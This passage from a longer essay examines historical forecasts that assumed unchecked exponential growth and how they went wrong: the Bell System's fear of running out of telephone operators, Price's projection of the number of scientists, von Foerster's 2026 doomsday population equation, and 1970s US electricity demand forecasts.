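The best-documented forecast that the American telephone industry would run out of operators comes from AT&T, the parent of the Bell System, a group of regional companies that ran roughly three-quarters of the country's telephones by 1930. The industry had had a substitute for operators since 1889, four decades before the forecast, whereas chemists still had to find a cheap way to fix nitrogen when Crookes gave his warning. It did not finish adopting the substitute until 1978.

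### Plugs, jacks and two operators

Early telephones had no dial. When a caller lifted the handset, a lamp lit on a switchboard at the exchange, the building where a district's telephone lines met. An "A" operator plugged a cord into the caller's socket, or jack, and asked for the number. If she could reach the other subscriber's jack, she plugged the other end of the cord into it. In most cases, though, she passed the call to a "B" operator, often in another exchange, who completed the connection and rang the telephone. Some calls also needed a "tandem" operator between the A and B operators.

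At busy times an A operator connected 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a history of AT&T's move to automatic switching. The A operator had more to do, since she also dealt with the caller, timed the call and wrote the billing ticket.

An exchange typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. In *Need of a Telephone Workers Industrial Union*, an operator who signed herself R. B. (1920) described rows of women sitting elbow to elbow before panels of quarter-inch holes. Each woman could reach 8,000 or 9,000 numbers by stretching as far as possible.

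### Why large cities needed more labour per call

A network of n subscribers contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the pairs. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual service as roughly proportional to the number of pairs.

That overstates the labour needed, because most pairs of subscribers never speak. In the industry figures they reproduce, the number of American telephones grew eightfold between 1902 and 1937, while calls per telephone fell from about 2,140 a year to 1,730. If calls had grown in proportion to the number of possible pairs, calls per telephone would have risen about eightfold.

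Much of the extra work came from handing calls between exchanges. A city with 45,000 subscribers needed about five exchanges. If these were equal in size and people called one another at random, four calls in five would go to a different exchange and need a B operator as well as an A operator. At the hourly rates above, an A operator spent about 14 seconds on a call and a B operator about 4, so the B operator added more than a quarter to the work on each of these calls. Tandem operators added more work, and everyone had more exchange names to learn. Labour therefore grew faster than the number of subscribers, but much more slowly than its square.

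The problem is hard to see in national figures. The industry employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 and 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had installed any dial telephones. These figures cover linemen and clerks as well as operators, and villages as well as cities, so New York or Chicago could still have had serious trouble. But they suggest that manual switching was still adequate in the country as a whole.

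### Orbach's memorandum

On 23 May 1930, W. M. Orbach wrote in a memorandum to an assistant to AT&T's president that if growth continued at its present rate, "in a few years we will need most of" a certain population. Feigenbaum and Gross found the memorandum in the company's archives. The story usually circulates in a looser form that cites no document, in which an unnamed Bell statistician calculates that every woman in America will have to work at a switchboard.

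Feigenbaum and Gross put the words "this population" in brackets at the end of the quotation. Their own wording, "essentially all of the young women in American cities", is stronger than Orbach's "most". It is unclear whether Orbach meant young women in general or only those AT&T was willing to hire, and the forecast is much more plausible for the smaller group.

According to census figures in *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), the telephone industry had 182,000 operators in 1930. About 108,000 of them were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mainly recruited. They made up 3.6% of the 2.97 million such women who had jobs outside farming. To employ half of those 2.97 million women, the industry would have needed nearly 14 times as many operators from this group, or 3.8 doublings.

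The total number of operators grew by 3.1% a year during the 1920s. At that rate, it would have doubled every 23 years and passed the number of young women in about 2017. But dial telephones were already holding the number down, so the 1910s growth rate of 6.3% a year is a fairer guide to what manual service would have needed. That rate moves the date to about 1973. Both dates are much more than "a few years" after 1930, even with the number of young women held constant.

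High turnover makes Orbach's claim more plausible. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so the industry might have had to hire 73,000 women annually to stay the same size. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940. Raising that share to half would have taken a little under two doublings, or about 21 years at the faster rate.

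AT&T was also choosy. A Women's Bureau report of 1946 described the ideal applicant as a high-school graduate of 18 or slightly older who lived with her family and had good eyesight, a pleasing voice and legible handwriting. The company hired no Black operators until after 1940. If Orbach was counting only women who met such standards and wanted the job, he may have been right about the date, but AT&T could have enlarged the supply by changing its own rules.

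### From Strowger's switch to Santa Catalina

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic switch in 1889. In the dial system that grew out of it, each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange until the selectors reached the number the caller wanted. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price 2019), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Strowger offered his system to Bell, which did not reply.

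Independent companies in small towns took up automatic switching instead, partly because they found it hard to staff a switchboard day and night for a handful of calls. AT&T tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. Manual switching was fast and reliable by then, and it took another decade of tests before the machines matched its speed and accuracy.

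In 1917 AT&T began advising its companies to install automatic switching in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. The first Bell dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of the Bell System in 1930 and 60% in 1940, despite a slowdown after the Depression. Wartime limits on copper use then stopped new installations. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, closed on 4 June 1978.

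AT&T had recommended the change 13 years before Orbach's forecast, so the forecast cannot have prompted it. An older worry about recruitment probably contributed, since the company's engineers were already citing a shortage of qualified operators in 1917.

Historians disagree about the main cause of the switch to dial. Price emphasises the steep rise in wages during and after the First World War, which would make the switch a response to higher labour costs as well as a substitution of machines for operators. Feigenbaum and Gross emphasise the difficulty of running large manual networks. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500. Cities where more young women had jobs did not switch any sooner, which is good evidence against local labour shortages as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against a national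 rise in wages, which would have affected every city at once.

### Everything attached to the switchboard

Replacing the switchboard meant changing much of the telephone business. Feigenbaum and Gross explain the difficulty with a simple model. Each activity, such as billing, combines some work of its own with some switching. Mechanising either part saves α/2, and using the same technology for both saves β. If the cost of an activity is 1 before any savings, then:

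| What the company mechanises | Running cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β |
| Switching only | 1 − α/2 |
| Switching and the other work | 1 − α − β |

A new switch on its own reduces running costs only if α/2 is larger than β. Otherwise the company has to change everything together, and the savings have to cover a much larger investment. Feigenbaum and Gross do not measure α or β, so the model shows how a delay could arise without showing how much of this one it explains. Their list of the changes AT&T had to make is more persuasive:

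- **Numbers.** Callers in large cities had been asking for an exchange by name, followed by four digits. AT&T put letters on the dial so that they could dial the start of the name, and issued new directories.
- **Equipment.** Subscribers needed telephones with dials. Exchanges needed rewiring and sometimes new buildings, along with switchboards that could connect dial telephones to manual ones.
- **Billing and help.** The A operator had timed calls, written tickets, and helped callers who were lost or in trouble. The companies had to find other ways to do all this.
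- **Customers' habits.** The companies taught people to dial through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations. Some customers resented it, and in 1930 the US Senate passed a resolution demanding its manual telephones back.
- **Prices.** Automatic exchanges replaced wages with large investments in machinery, and regulators had to approve any change in telephone rates.

Preparing an exchange for the changeover took two or three years, although the changeover itself took only minutes. AT&T got better at it with practice, so these obstacles explain why the company started late better than they explain why it then took six decades to finish. Small exchanges were a bigger reason for the slow finish, because they had less complexity to remove and converting them saved less. In 1940 more than two-fifths of Americans lived in rural areas, and Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents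 when its exchange was converted.

Being a regulated monopoly may have affected how quickly AT&T automated, but other countries were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia took from 1912 to 1991. State-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries.

### More dials and more operators

The number of operators kept rising for a decade after AT&T began installing dials, fell in the 1930s, and then reached a new peak around 1950.

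| Year | Operators in the US telephone industry |
|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 |
| 1920 | 135,000 |
| 1930 | 182,000 |
| 1940 | 153,000 |
| About 1950 | 342,000 |
| 1960 | under 250,000 |
| 1984 | 40,000 |
| 2019 | 1,460 |

The figures up to 1940 are the census counts that Feigenbaum and Gross use, and the later ones come from Price. Price's figure for 1920, 178,000 operators, differs from the census count, so some of the jump after 1940 may reflect a difference in counting. The peak is not in much doubt, since ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history website, gives a figure of over 350,000 in the late 1940s for AT&T alone.

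Conversable Economist says that another million or so operators worked on private switchboards in offices and hotels in 1950. That is hard to believe, since the 1940 census found only 41,000 operators outside the telephone industry.

Employment held up because people made more calls. Between 1922 and 1937, the number of women the industry employed per million calls fell by 28%, but the number of calls rose by 36%. As a result, the industry employed about 203,000 women in 1937, compared with 208,000 in 1922, and most were operators. Dial exchanges also still needed people for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies.

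The local effects were much harsher. Feigenbaum and Gross report that the number of operators fell by nearly 50% after the changeover in cities of up to 100,000 people, but their estimate is in logarithms and converts to a fall of about 36%. Both figures are well below the 70 to 80% that AT&T's engineers had expected in large cities.

Soon after Orbach's memorandum, the more urgent problem was finding work for operators who had lost their jobs. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020), an earlier version of the census study, cites a 1933 government survey of 78 women whose exchanges had switched to dial. A year later, the telephone company had re-employed 18 of them, 33 had found work elsewhere and 27 had no job. Younger women entering the labour market did better. Their overall employment rate did not fall in cities that switched to dial, because office and restaurant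 jobs grew.

Later forecasts about operators were no more accurate than Orbach's. In 1940 Rose Sullivan told a congressional committee that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", which was wrong by more than three decades. By the early 1960s the prevailing error was to underestimate mechanisation. The economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker wrote in a 1964 book that the decline in operators might be nearly over, because she could foresee no machine that would handle credit-card calls, emergency calls or long-distance calls from coin boxes. She quoted an AT&T executive vice-president who accepted that almost every telephone would soon have a dial but still expected to need "about the same number of operators we need now, perhaps more".

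Bell installed its first permanent fully electronic exchange a year later, in Succasunna, New Jersey. Between 1960 and 1984 the number of operators fell by more than four-fifths. Baker and the executive had seen dials and operators increase together for much of the previous forty years, and they assumed that people would keep doing the work that machines could not yet do.

### Did every caller become an operator?

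People often say that the failed forecast came true after all, because everyone who dials a number is doing an operator's job. This is partly true. Milton Mueller, a historian of the telephone, told Price that with automatic switching "the customer was actually doing work". Bell's managers had made the same objection to the dial when defending manual service.

But the customer took over only a small part of the job. The operator had listened to the number, found the right jack, made the connection and kept track of the call. Now the caller entered the number, and machines did most of the rest. If dialling took ten seconds, callers would have needed about 88 million hours to dial all of the 31.6 billion calls Americans made in 1927. That is equivalent to 44,000 people working full time, about a quarter of the number of operators in 1930. Spread across all telephones, the dialling time comes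 to 47 seconds a day for each. The extra work was less than this, because callers had previously spent time waiting for an operator and telling her the number. AT&T also did not have to recruit these callers, and recruitment was the problem Orbach had described.

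## Scientists and world population: growth that levelled off

In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, made an argument about scientists like the one Orbach had made about telephone operators. He wrote in *Little Science, Big Science* that science could not grow another hundredfold, because there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". The passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, puts "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. Three years earlier, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had predicted doomsday for the whole human race on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

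### A hundredfold more scientists

Price counted journals, papers and scientists, and reported in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965) that papers and scientists had both doubled every 10 to 15 years for almost three centuries. The sociologists Robert Merton and Harriet Zuckerman later put the doubling time for scientists at about 15 years (quoted in Science Surf's *Doubling time*). At Price's rates, a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings, takes 66 to 100 years.

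According to a June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, trained scientific workers already made up about 2% of the American labour force. A hundredfold increase would mean two scientists per worker but less than one per person, since only about two Americans in five were in the labour force. The forecast was therefore exaggerated, but this hardly matters because the labour force would have run out first. Every worker would have been a scientist after 5.6 doublings, between 2019 and 2048 if the labour force stayed the same size.

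Money would have run out even sooner. According to the review, Price found that the number of good scientists rises only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research rises as the square of that total. Tripling the number of good scientists would therefore take nine times as many scientists and 81 times the money. The country was already spending about 2% of its national product on research and development, so an 81-fold increase would have exceeded its entire national product.

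Price thought science grew at a steady percentage because old research breeds new. The average paper received one citation a year, and a new paper cited about 12 earlier ones, so every 12 existing papers led to one new paper a year, which is growth of about 8%. This is more bookkeeping than explanation, because every reference in one paper is a citation for another, so the figures would agree whatever caused the growth.

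### The S-shaped curve

Price expected science to follow a logistic curve, which starts like steady percentage growth and then flattens towards a ceiling in the shape of a stretched S. Biologists had found that fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes multiply in roughly this way. If N is the present number, M the ceiling and r the growth rate when N is very small, then:

growth rate = r × (1 − N/M)

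When the population is at 1% of the ceiling, the bracket is 0.99 and growth is almost unchecked. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved and the yearly increase in numbers is at its largest. After that, the yearly increase gets smaller.

Price saw growth falling behind the old trend from about 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries. He calculated that the change from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times whatever the ceiling is, so he expected a virtual breakdown of the old pattern 30 to 45 years later, between 1980 and 1995. The calculation depends on where the change is taken to begin and end. On a logistic curve, rising from 26% to 74% of the ceiling takes three doubling times, while rising from 10% to 90% takes more than six.

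He also allowed that numbers might swing up and down near the ceiling, or that changed conditions might start a new curve on top of the old one, as happened with the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages. He thought science in developing countries might keep the world total doubling at its usual rate even as the leading countries slowed.

### How many researchers there are now

Growth in the number of scientists worldwide has also slowed, but not stopped. The number rose by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021). That is 3.3% a year, which doubles the number in about 22 years. World population was growing by a little over 1% a year, so the share of people doing research was still rising, but it remains near one in a thousand. These figures are not directly comparable with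 Price's because UNESCO includes the social sciences and humanities and converts part-time work into full-time equivalents (Our World in Data, 2025).

Spending on science rose by nearly 20% over the same four years. Spending per scientist therefore rose, as Price expected, but more slowly than his square law implies. Under that law, a 13.7% increase in scientists would have raised spending by 29%.

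Estimates of the growth of science vary with what is measured. The physicist David Goodstein argued in *The Big Crunch* (1994) that the exponential expansion of science had ended about 25 years earlier. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, describe it as virtually uninterrupted, with the literature doubling every 12 years. If papers are doubling every 12 years and researchers every 22, each researcher is putting their name to more papers, and the literature is a poor guide to the number of researchers. Goodstein was closer to right about researchers, although "ended" is too strong when their number still grows by 3% a year. Individual fields can still grow at the old rate. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, the number of people publishing in astronomy has risen about tenfold in fifty years, which is a doubling every 15 years.

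Wang and Barabási also repeat Price's best-known claim, that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. This follows from a doubling time of 15 years. Over a scientist's adult life of about 45 years, the total grows eightfold, so seven-eighths of all scientists started within that period. If the number kept doubling, but only every 22 years, the share would settle at about three-quarters.

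Price was right that growth would slow, and roughly right about when. But a count of researchers doesn't show whether it slowed because money and talent ran short, as he expected, or because the need for researchers was largely met.

### An equation that reaches infinity

Von Foerster and his colleagues rejected the logistic curve for human beings. Fruit flies compete for food, so a crowded bottle slows their growth. People can talk to one another and cooperate, and Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that a larger population might therefore be better at overcoming nature and grow faster. They wrote an equation in which the growth rate rises with the size of the population. To test it, they collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to be copied from one another. The best fit to the rest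 was:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Because the exponent is close to 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. As that number approaches zero, the predicted population approaches infinity.

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the population doubles whenever the time left halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, then 8, then 4, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the 67 years. A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year takes the same time for every doubling, so it never becomes infinite.

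On such a curve, the population passes the ceiling at almost the same date whatever the ceiling's size. The world has about 53 million square miles of land. Under the equation, the population reaches one person per square metre of that land only eleven hours before it becomes infinite.

The authors also ran the equation backwards for fun, which put the first human 200 billion years ago, more than eight times the universe's estimated age at the time. They accepted that the formula could not hold that far back.

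They were also joking about the day. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the population scientist Joel Cohen pointed out in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the prediction. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says von Foerster wanted to show that people should act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

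The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Its final section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a means of holding the population steady. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family, and one suggestion was to tax larger families heavily. Its authors expected technology to keep providing enough food, as it had for a hundred generations, but thought their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" by overcrowding.

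### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

For 1974, when there were 52.87 years left, the equation divides 179 billion by 52.87 to the power 0.99, which is 50.8, and gives a population of 3.5 billion. The actual population reached 4 billion that year, according to *News just in* (Hart, 2026). For November 2022, when there were four years left, the equation gives 45 billion, but the actual population was 8 billion.

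| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8 |
| Mid-2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

Our World in Data (2022) found that the world has added a billion people every 12 years since 1975, and the actual figures for 1987 and 1999 follow from this.

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961. In 1962 came a reply by the same team, whose title contrasted "projections" with "forecasts", roughly the distinction between a conditional statement and a prediction. Later checks supported the paper for a surprisingly long time. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two from *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975, and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. The table supports Umpleby's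 conclusion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to decline only around 1993.

But the growth rate had begun to fall thirty years before that. It peaked at 2.1% a year between 1962 and 1965, according to The News International's *Growing world population to be 8 billion by 15th*, or at 2.28% in 1963, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2025). The hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising. It implied an average of 2.2% a year between 1975 and 1987, but the actual average was 1.9%. The total stayed above the curve into the 1990s only because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the equation required. Comparing growth rates as well as totals in 1987 would have shown that growth had already slowed below the rate the equation required.

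In mid-2026 the world's population was 8.30 billion and growing by 0.83% a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). At that rate it would double in 84 years.

### Fewer births per woman

Women had about five children each on average in 1960 and have about 2.2 now, according to Hart. Yearly births fell from 32 per thousand people to 16, the halving von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for. The population is still growing because death rates have fallen too. With 16 births per thousand and growth of 0.83%, the death rate must be only about eight per thousand.

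Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Turner (2025) writes in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* that, over the past half-century, fertility has consistently been low where prosperity and education for women coincide. Contraception made smaller families easier to plan, and parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to have the family they want. Not all couples were free to choose. China limited many to one child from 1980, although its birth rate had already fallen steeply during the 1970s.

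Population growth slowed because the reasons for having large families faded, not because of a shortage. If hunger or crowding had stopped the growth, births would have fallen first where food was scarcest, or deaths would have risen. Instead, fertility fell furthest in rich countries with plenty to eat, and death rates declined. This makes population the clearest case of saturation among the historical forecasts.

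The paper can't have caused the turn, since the growth rate peaked within about five years of its publication. Wider alarm about population may have helped slow growth by winning support for family planning, but much of that alarm came late. Paul and Anne Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, the best-known warning of the period, in 1968, after the growth rate had peaked.

### Finding the ceiling from below

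A forecaster can know that growth will level off without knowing at what level. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first grow equally fast, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. By the time unchecked growth would have reached 10, the first has reached 9.2 and the second 9.9. Although the ceilings differ by a factor of ten, the quantities differ by only 8%, about the same as the scatter in von Foerster's population estimates. The difference becomes obvious only once the first quantity is much closer to its ceiling.

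The date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity is just as hard to pin down. The web article *End of the world in 2026?* shows that raising the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17 moves doomsday to about 2100, and the curve still fits the data reasonably well. The published margin of five and a half years covered only the scatter of the estimates around one curve, fitted to the figures available in 1960, and did not allow for the possibility that it was the wrong curve.

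Demographers now have much better data, including births by mothers' age in most countries, but they still disagree about the peak in world population. Scientific American's *The World Population Just Hit 8 Billion* reported that the UN cut its projection for 2100 from 11 billion to 10.4 billion in 2022. By 2024 the UN expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the peak at 10.6 billion in 2092. IntelliNews' *Global population growth is slowing* gives UN figures for a faster fall in birth rates, with a peak of just under 10 billion in the early 2060s. It also cites a *Lancet* study that projects 8.8 billion people in 2100, or as few as 6.3 billion if development is rapid. Most of these projections show a decline after the peak, which a logistic curve cannot produce.

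### Researchers without births

Von Foerster's equation depended on a loop in which more people meant better technology, and better technology supported more people. The loop broke when richer societies began having fewer children. In *1960*, Scott Alexander (2019) suggests that AI could restore it. If money can buy machines that do research, economic output can fund more research without population growth, and hyperbolic growth might resume, this time in technology and output.

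One objection is that research has been getting harder. Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, also discusses a study by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who compared the number of researchers with the growth in economic productivity. By their method, the average researcher has become about 25 times less productive over ninety years at making discoveries that lead to growth. A huge increase in the number of researchers has therefore done little more than keep growth steady. To speed up growth, the number of AI researchers would have to rise faster than discoveries get harder to make, and the population figures behind the 1960 equation don't include an estimate of either rate.

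## US electricity in the 1970s: planning for a doubling every ten years

American electric utilities expected demand for power to keep rising by about 7% a year, which would double it roughly every ten years, and they ordered power stations to match. Growth in demand slowed sharply after 1973. By the end of 1982 the utilities had cancelled 100 nuclear reactors, and their customers and taxpayers bore most of the cost.

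### Why utilities trusted 7%

According to *Electricity Planning* (1980), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, electricity demand had risen almost every year since the industry began and had doubled about every ten years. As demand grew, utilities built ever larger generators, which made power cheaper, so customers used more of it. Most companies forecast demand by extending the past trend, which GAO thought reasonable for the 1950s and 1960s, when energy was cheap and the economy grew steadily.

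In 1956 the United Nations used much the same growth rate to forecast electricity use for the whole world. It expected use to rise from about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 1952 to 5,000 in 1975, according to Bloomberg News' *Over-Estimating the Short Term and Under-Estimating the Long Term* (2021). It then expected growth to slow to about 5.5% a year, with use reaching 19,000 TWh in 2000. The forecast for 1975 was 7% too low, so it would have looked slightly cautious at the time, but the forecast for 2000 was almost 49% too high.

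The growth rates in this table come from *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993), a report for a US government laboratory. The yearly increases follow from those rates and 1990 sales of 2,669 TWh.

| Decade | Growth in US electricity sales (% a year) | Average yearly increase (TWh) | Growth of the economy (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 9.0 | 39 | 3.3 |
| 1960s | 7.3 | 70 | 3.8 |
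| 1970s | 4.2 | 69 | 2.8 |
| 1980s | 2.6 | 60 | 2.7 |

US electricity use kept growing by about as much each year as it had in the 1960s, but the yearly increase stopped getting bigger. Ritchie, in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*, also finds that total generation followed a remarkably straight line in the late twentieth century. A 1970 forecast that added 70 TWh a year would have been 4% too high for 1990, while one that assumed 7% annual growth would have been twice the actual figure. For British coal, Armstrong's assumption of equal yearly increases had likewise proved more accurate than Jevons's fixed percentage. Still, a forecaster in 1970 had little reason to choose the straight line, because the average yearly increase had just risen by more than three-quarters from one decade to the next.

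### Twelve hundred gigawatts of nuclear power

At 7% a year, US electricity sales would have grown from about 1,375 TWh in 1970 to nearly 10,500 TWh in 2000. That is roughly three times actual US sales in 2000, and about four-fifths of the electricity the whole world used that year.

In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr noted that the share of US energy going into power stations had been growing by 2.6% a year, and he extended the trend to about 50% in 2000. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of old energy forecasts, point out that the share cannot exceed 100% and that Starr did not consider when the trend would reach that limit. A quantity growing by 2.6% a year doubles in 27 years, so the share would have reached 100% in 2027. The actual share in 2000 was 33%.

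The government expected nuclear reactors to supply much of the new power. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast 825 to 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences puts the official forecast at 1,200 GW and the actual capacity at 98 GW. It credits the forecast to the Energy Information Administration, but the figure probably dates from the Commission's time. Congress did not create the department that includes the Energy Information Administration until 1977, and by 1975 officials had already cut the low end of their forecast from 850 GW to 625 GW, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

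US power stations of every kind had a total capacity of about 545 GW in 1979. The Academy's figures include almost 700 GW of new nuclear capacity in the 1990s alone, or one large reactor every five days for ten years. If 1,200 GW of reactors had run 70% of the time, about what American reactors managed in the early 1990s, they would have generated some 7,400 TWh a year, more than twice the country's total electricity sales in 2000. Even if reactors had been as cheap as the Commission hoped, the country would have had no use for that many without growth close to 7% a year.

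### The NERC fan

Total electricity sales fell in 1974, during a recession that followed the Arab oil embargo. That year NERC, the utilities' reliability council, began publishing annual forecasts for the whole country, compiled from its members' figures. Plotted on one chart, the forecasts form a fan, because each starts near the latest actual demand and climbs less steeply than the one before. Nelson, Peck and Uhler report in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (1989) that the forecasts were too high and that NERC had cut its expected growth rate every year.

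NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a summary of Hudson's report, lists NERC's forecasts of annual growth in demand over the following ten years: 5.7% in 1977, 4.7% in 1979, 3.4% in 1981 and 2.2% in 1985. The 1980 forecast of 4.0% a year implied a 48% rise in demand over a decade. Sales rose by 29% in the 1980s, or about 2.6% a year, so the 1980 forecast was still 1.4 percentage points too high, even though NERC had cut its forecast by 1.7 points in three years.

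### A slower economy or dearer power?

*NERC summary load forecasts*, a study for EPRI, the utilities' research institute, examined the forecasts from 1974 to 1983 and suggested two reasons they were too high. The economy had grown more slowly than the utilities expected. The utilities had also either not expected high prices to last or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them.

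By a rough estimate from Hudson's figures, the slower economy caused less than half of the slowdown in electricity sales. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, growth in electricity sales fell by 4.7 percentage points and economic growth by 1.1 points. The main forecasts of the early 1990s implied that each 1% of economic growth raised electricity use by 0.65 to 0.9%. At that rate, the slower economy accounts for one point at most, about a fifth of the slowdown. In the 1960s, however, electricity use had grown 1.9 times as fast as the economy, and using that ratio raises the economy's share to 45%. This share is too high, because falling prices had caused some of the extra growth in electricity use.

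Hudson doubts that price was one of the reasons demand grew more slowly. After allowing for inflation, electricity cost little more in the following two decades than in 1970, and less than in 1960. The prices of oil, gas and coal rose far more, which should have pushed factories towards electricity. Hudson gives more weight to conservation, better information for consumers and efficiency standards for appliances.

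This objection leaves out the earlier fall in prices. Cheaper power had been adding to growth throughout the 1960s, and that boost would have faded once prices stopped falling, even if they had never risen. Hudson's own report reproduces estimates by the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association, that falling real prices added 1.5 percentage points to growth in 1987 and 1.4 in 1988. If falling prices raised growth that much in the late 1980s, the end of falling prices in the 1970s probably slowed it. Price was therefore very likely a main cause of the slowdown, though its share is uncertain.

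### Why customers took years to respond

Economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in price. They estimate it separately for the short run and the long run. Acton (1983), in *Demand forecasting and revenue requirements, with implications for consideration in British Columbia*, reviewed 50 studies of both. The long-run response is usually much larger, because it builds up in stages:

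1. **Rates rise.** The utility pays more for fuel, construction and borrowing, and asks its state regulator to approve higher rates.
2. **Habits change.** Customers turn off lights and adjust thermostats, but they still own the same refrigerators, motors and buildings.
3. **Equipment changes.** When something wears out, its owner has a reason to buy a more efficient replacement.
4. **Manufacturers and governments respond.** Companies design better models and officials set minimum standards, which again affect only new equipment.

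Suppose every appliance lasts 15 years, and a single price rise persuades people to buy replacements that use 30% less power. They replace one-fifteenth of their appliances in the first year, which cuts total use by 2%. The saving reaches 10% after five years and 30% after 15. The one price rise therefore takes at least two percentage points off growth every year for 15 years. This invented example shows why the forecasters were slow to notice. In any single year they would have seen a small shortfall, which they could blame on a mild summer or a weak economy.

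Customers sometimes respond to price faster. Houston Lighting & Power found that when apartment blocks gave each tenant a separate meter, electricity use fell by half on average as soon as the first bills arrived. But these tenants had gone from paying nothing for an extra kilowatt-hour to paying the full rate, a much bigger change than an ordinary price rise.

Acton argued that forecasters who left out customers' response to price would cause utilities to overbuild, and so raise rates. A power station costs much the same to own whether or not customers need it. If they use less electricity than the utility expected, it has to recover that cost from fewer kilowatt-hours, so it asks for another rate rise and customers cut back further.

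### Air conditioners and factories

Saturation slowed the growth of demand in homes. Residential sales grew by 8.8% a year in the 1960s but only 2.6% a year in the 1980s. In California's Sacramento valley, almost every household had an air conditioner by the late 1970s, so the state's energy commission argued that demand for cooling would not grow much more. The commission was right. Craig and colleagues report that total electricity use for home air conditioning changed little between 1975 and 1999. They add that the argument would have failed if people had bought bigger houses or kept them cooler. The state's efficiency standards also helped to hold down electricity use.

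Growth in industrial sales had been slowing for longer, from 8.3% a year in the 1950s to 5.8% in the 1960s and 1.3% in the 1980s. Manufacturing shifted from basic materials to products that take less energy to make, and factories used less material in each product. Some companies also began generating more of their own power. In 1990 non-utility generators used about 111 TWh of their own power, equal to 4% of utility sales, so a small part of the apparent slowdown came from companies replacing utility power with their own.

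### What a good forecaster could have known

Nelson and colleagues compared NERC's forecasts with those of simple models built by standard methods. This is a fairer test than comparing NERC's forecasts only with what happened, because it allows for surprises that any competent forecaster would have missed.

More elaborate methods might not have helped. Craig and colleagues cite an analysis of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 which found that econometric models, which estimate demand from variables such as price and income, were no more accurate than forecasts based on trends and judgement. In 1979 the economist Dale Jorgenson and a co-author assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that proved about right, but still overestimated US energy use by more than 60%.

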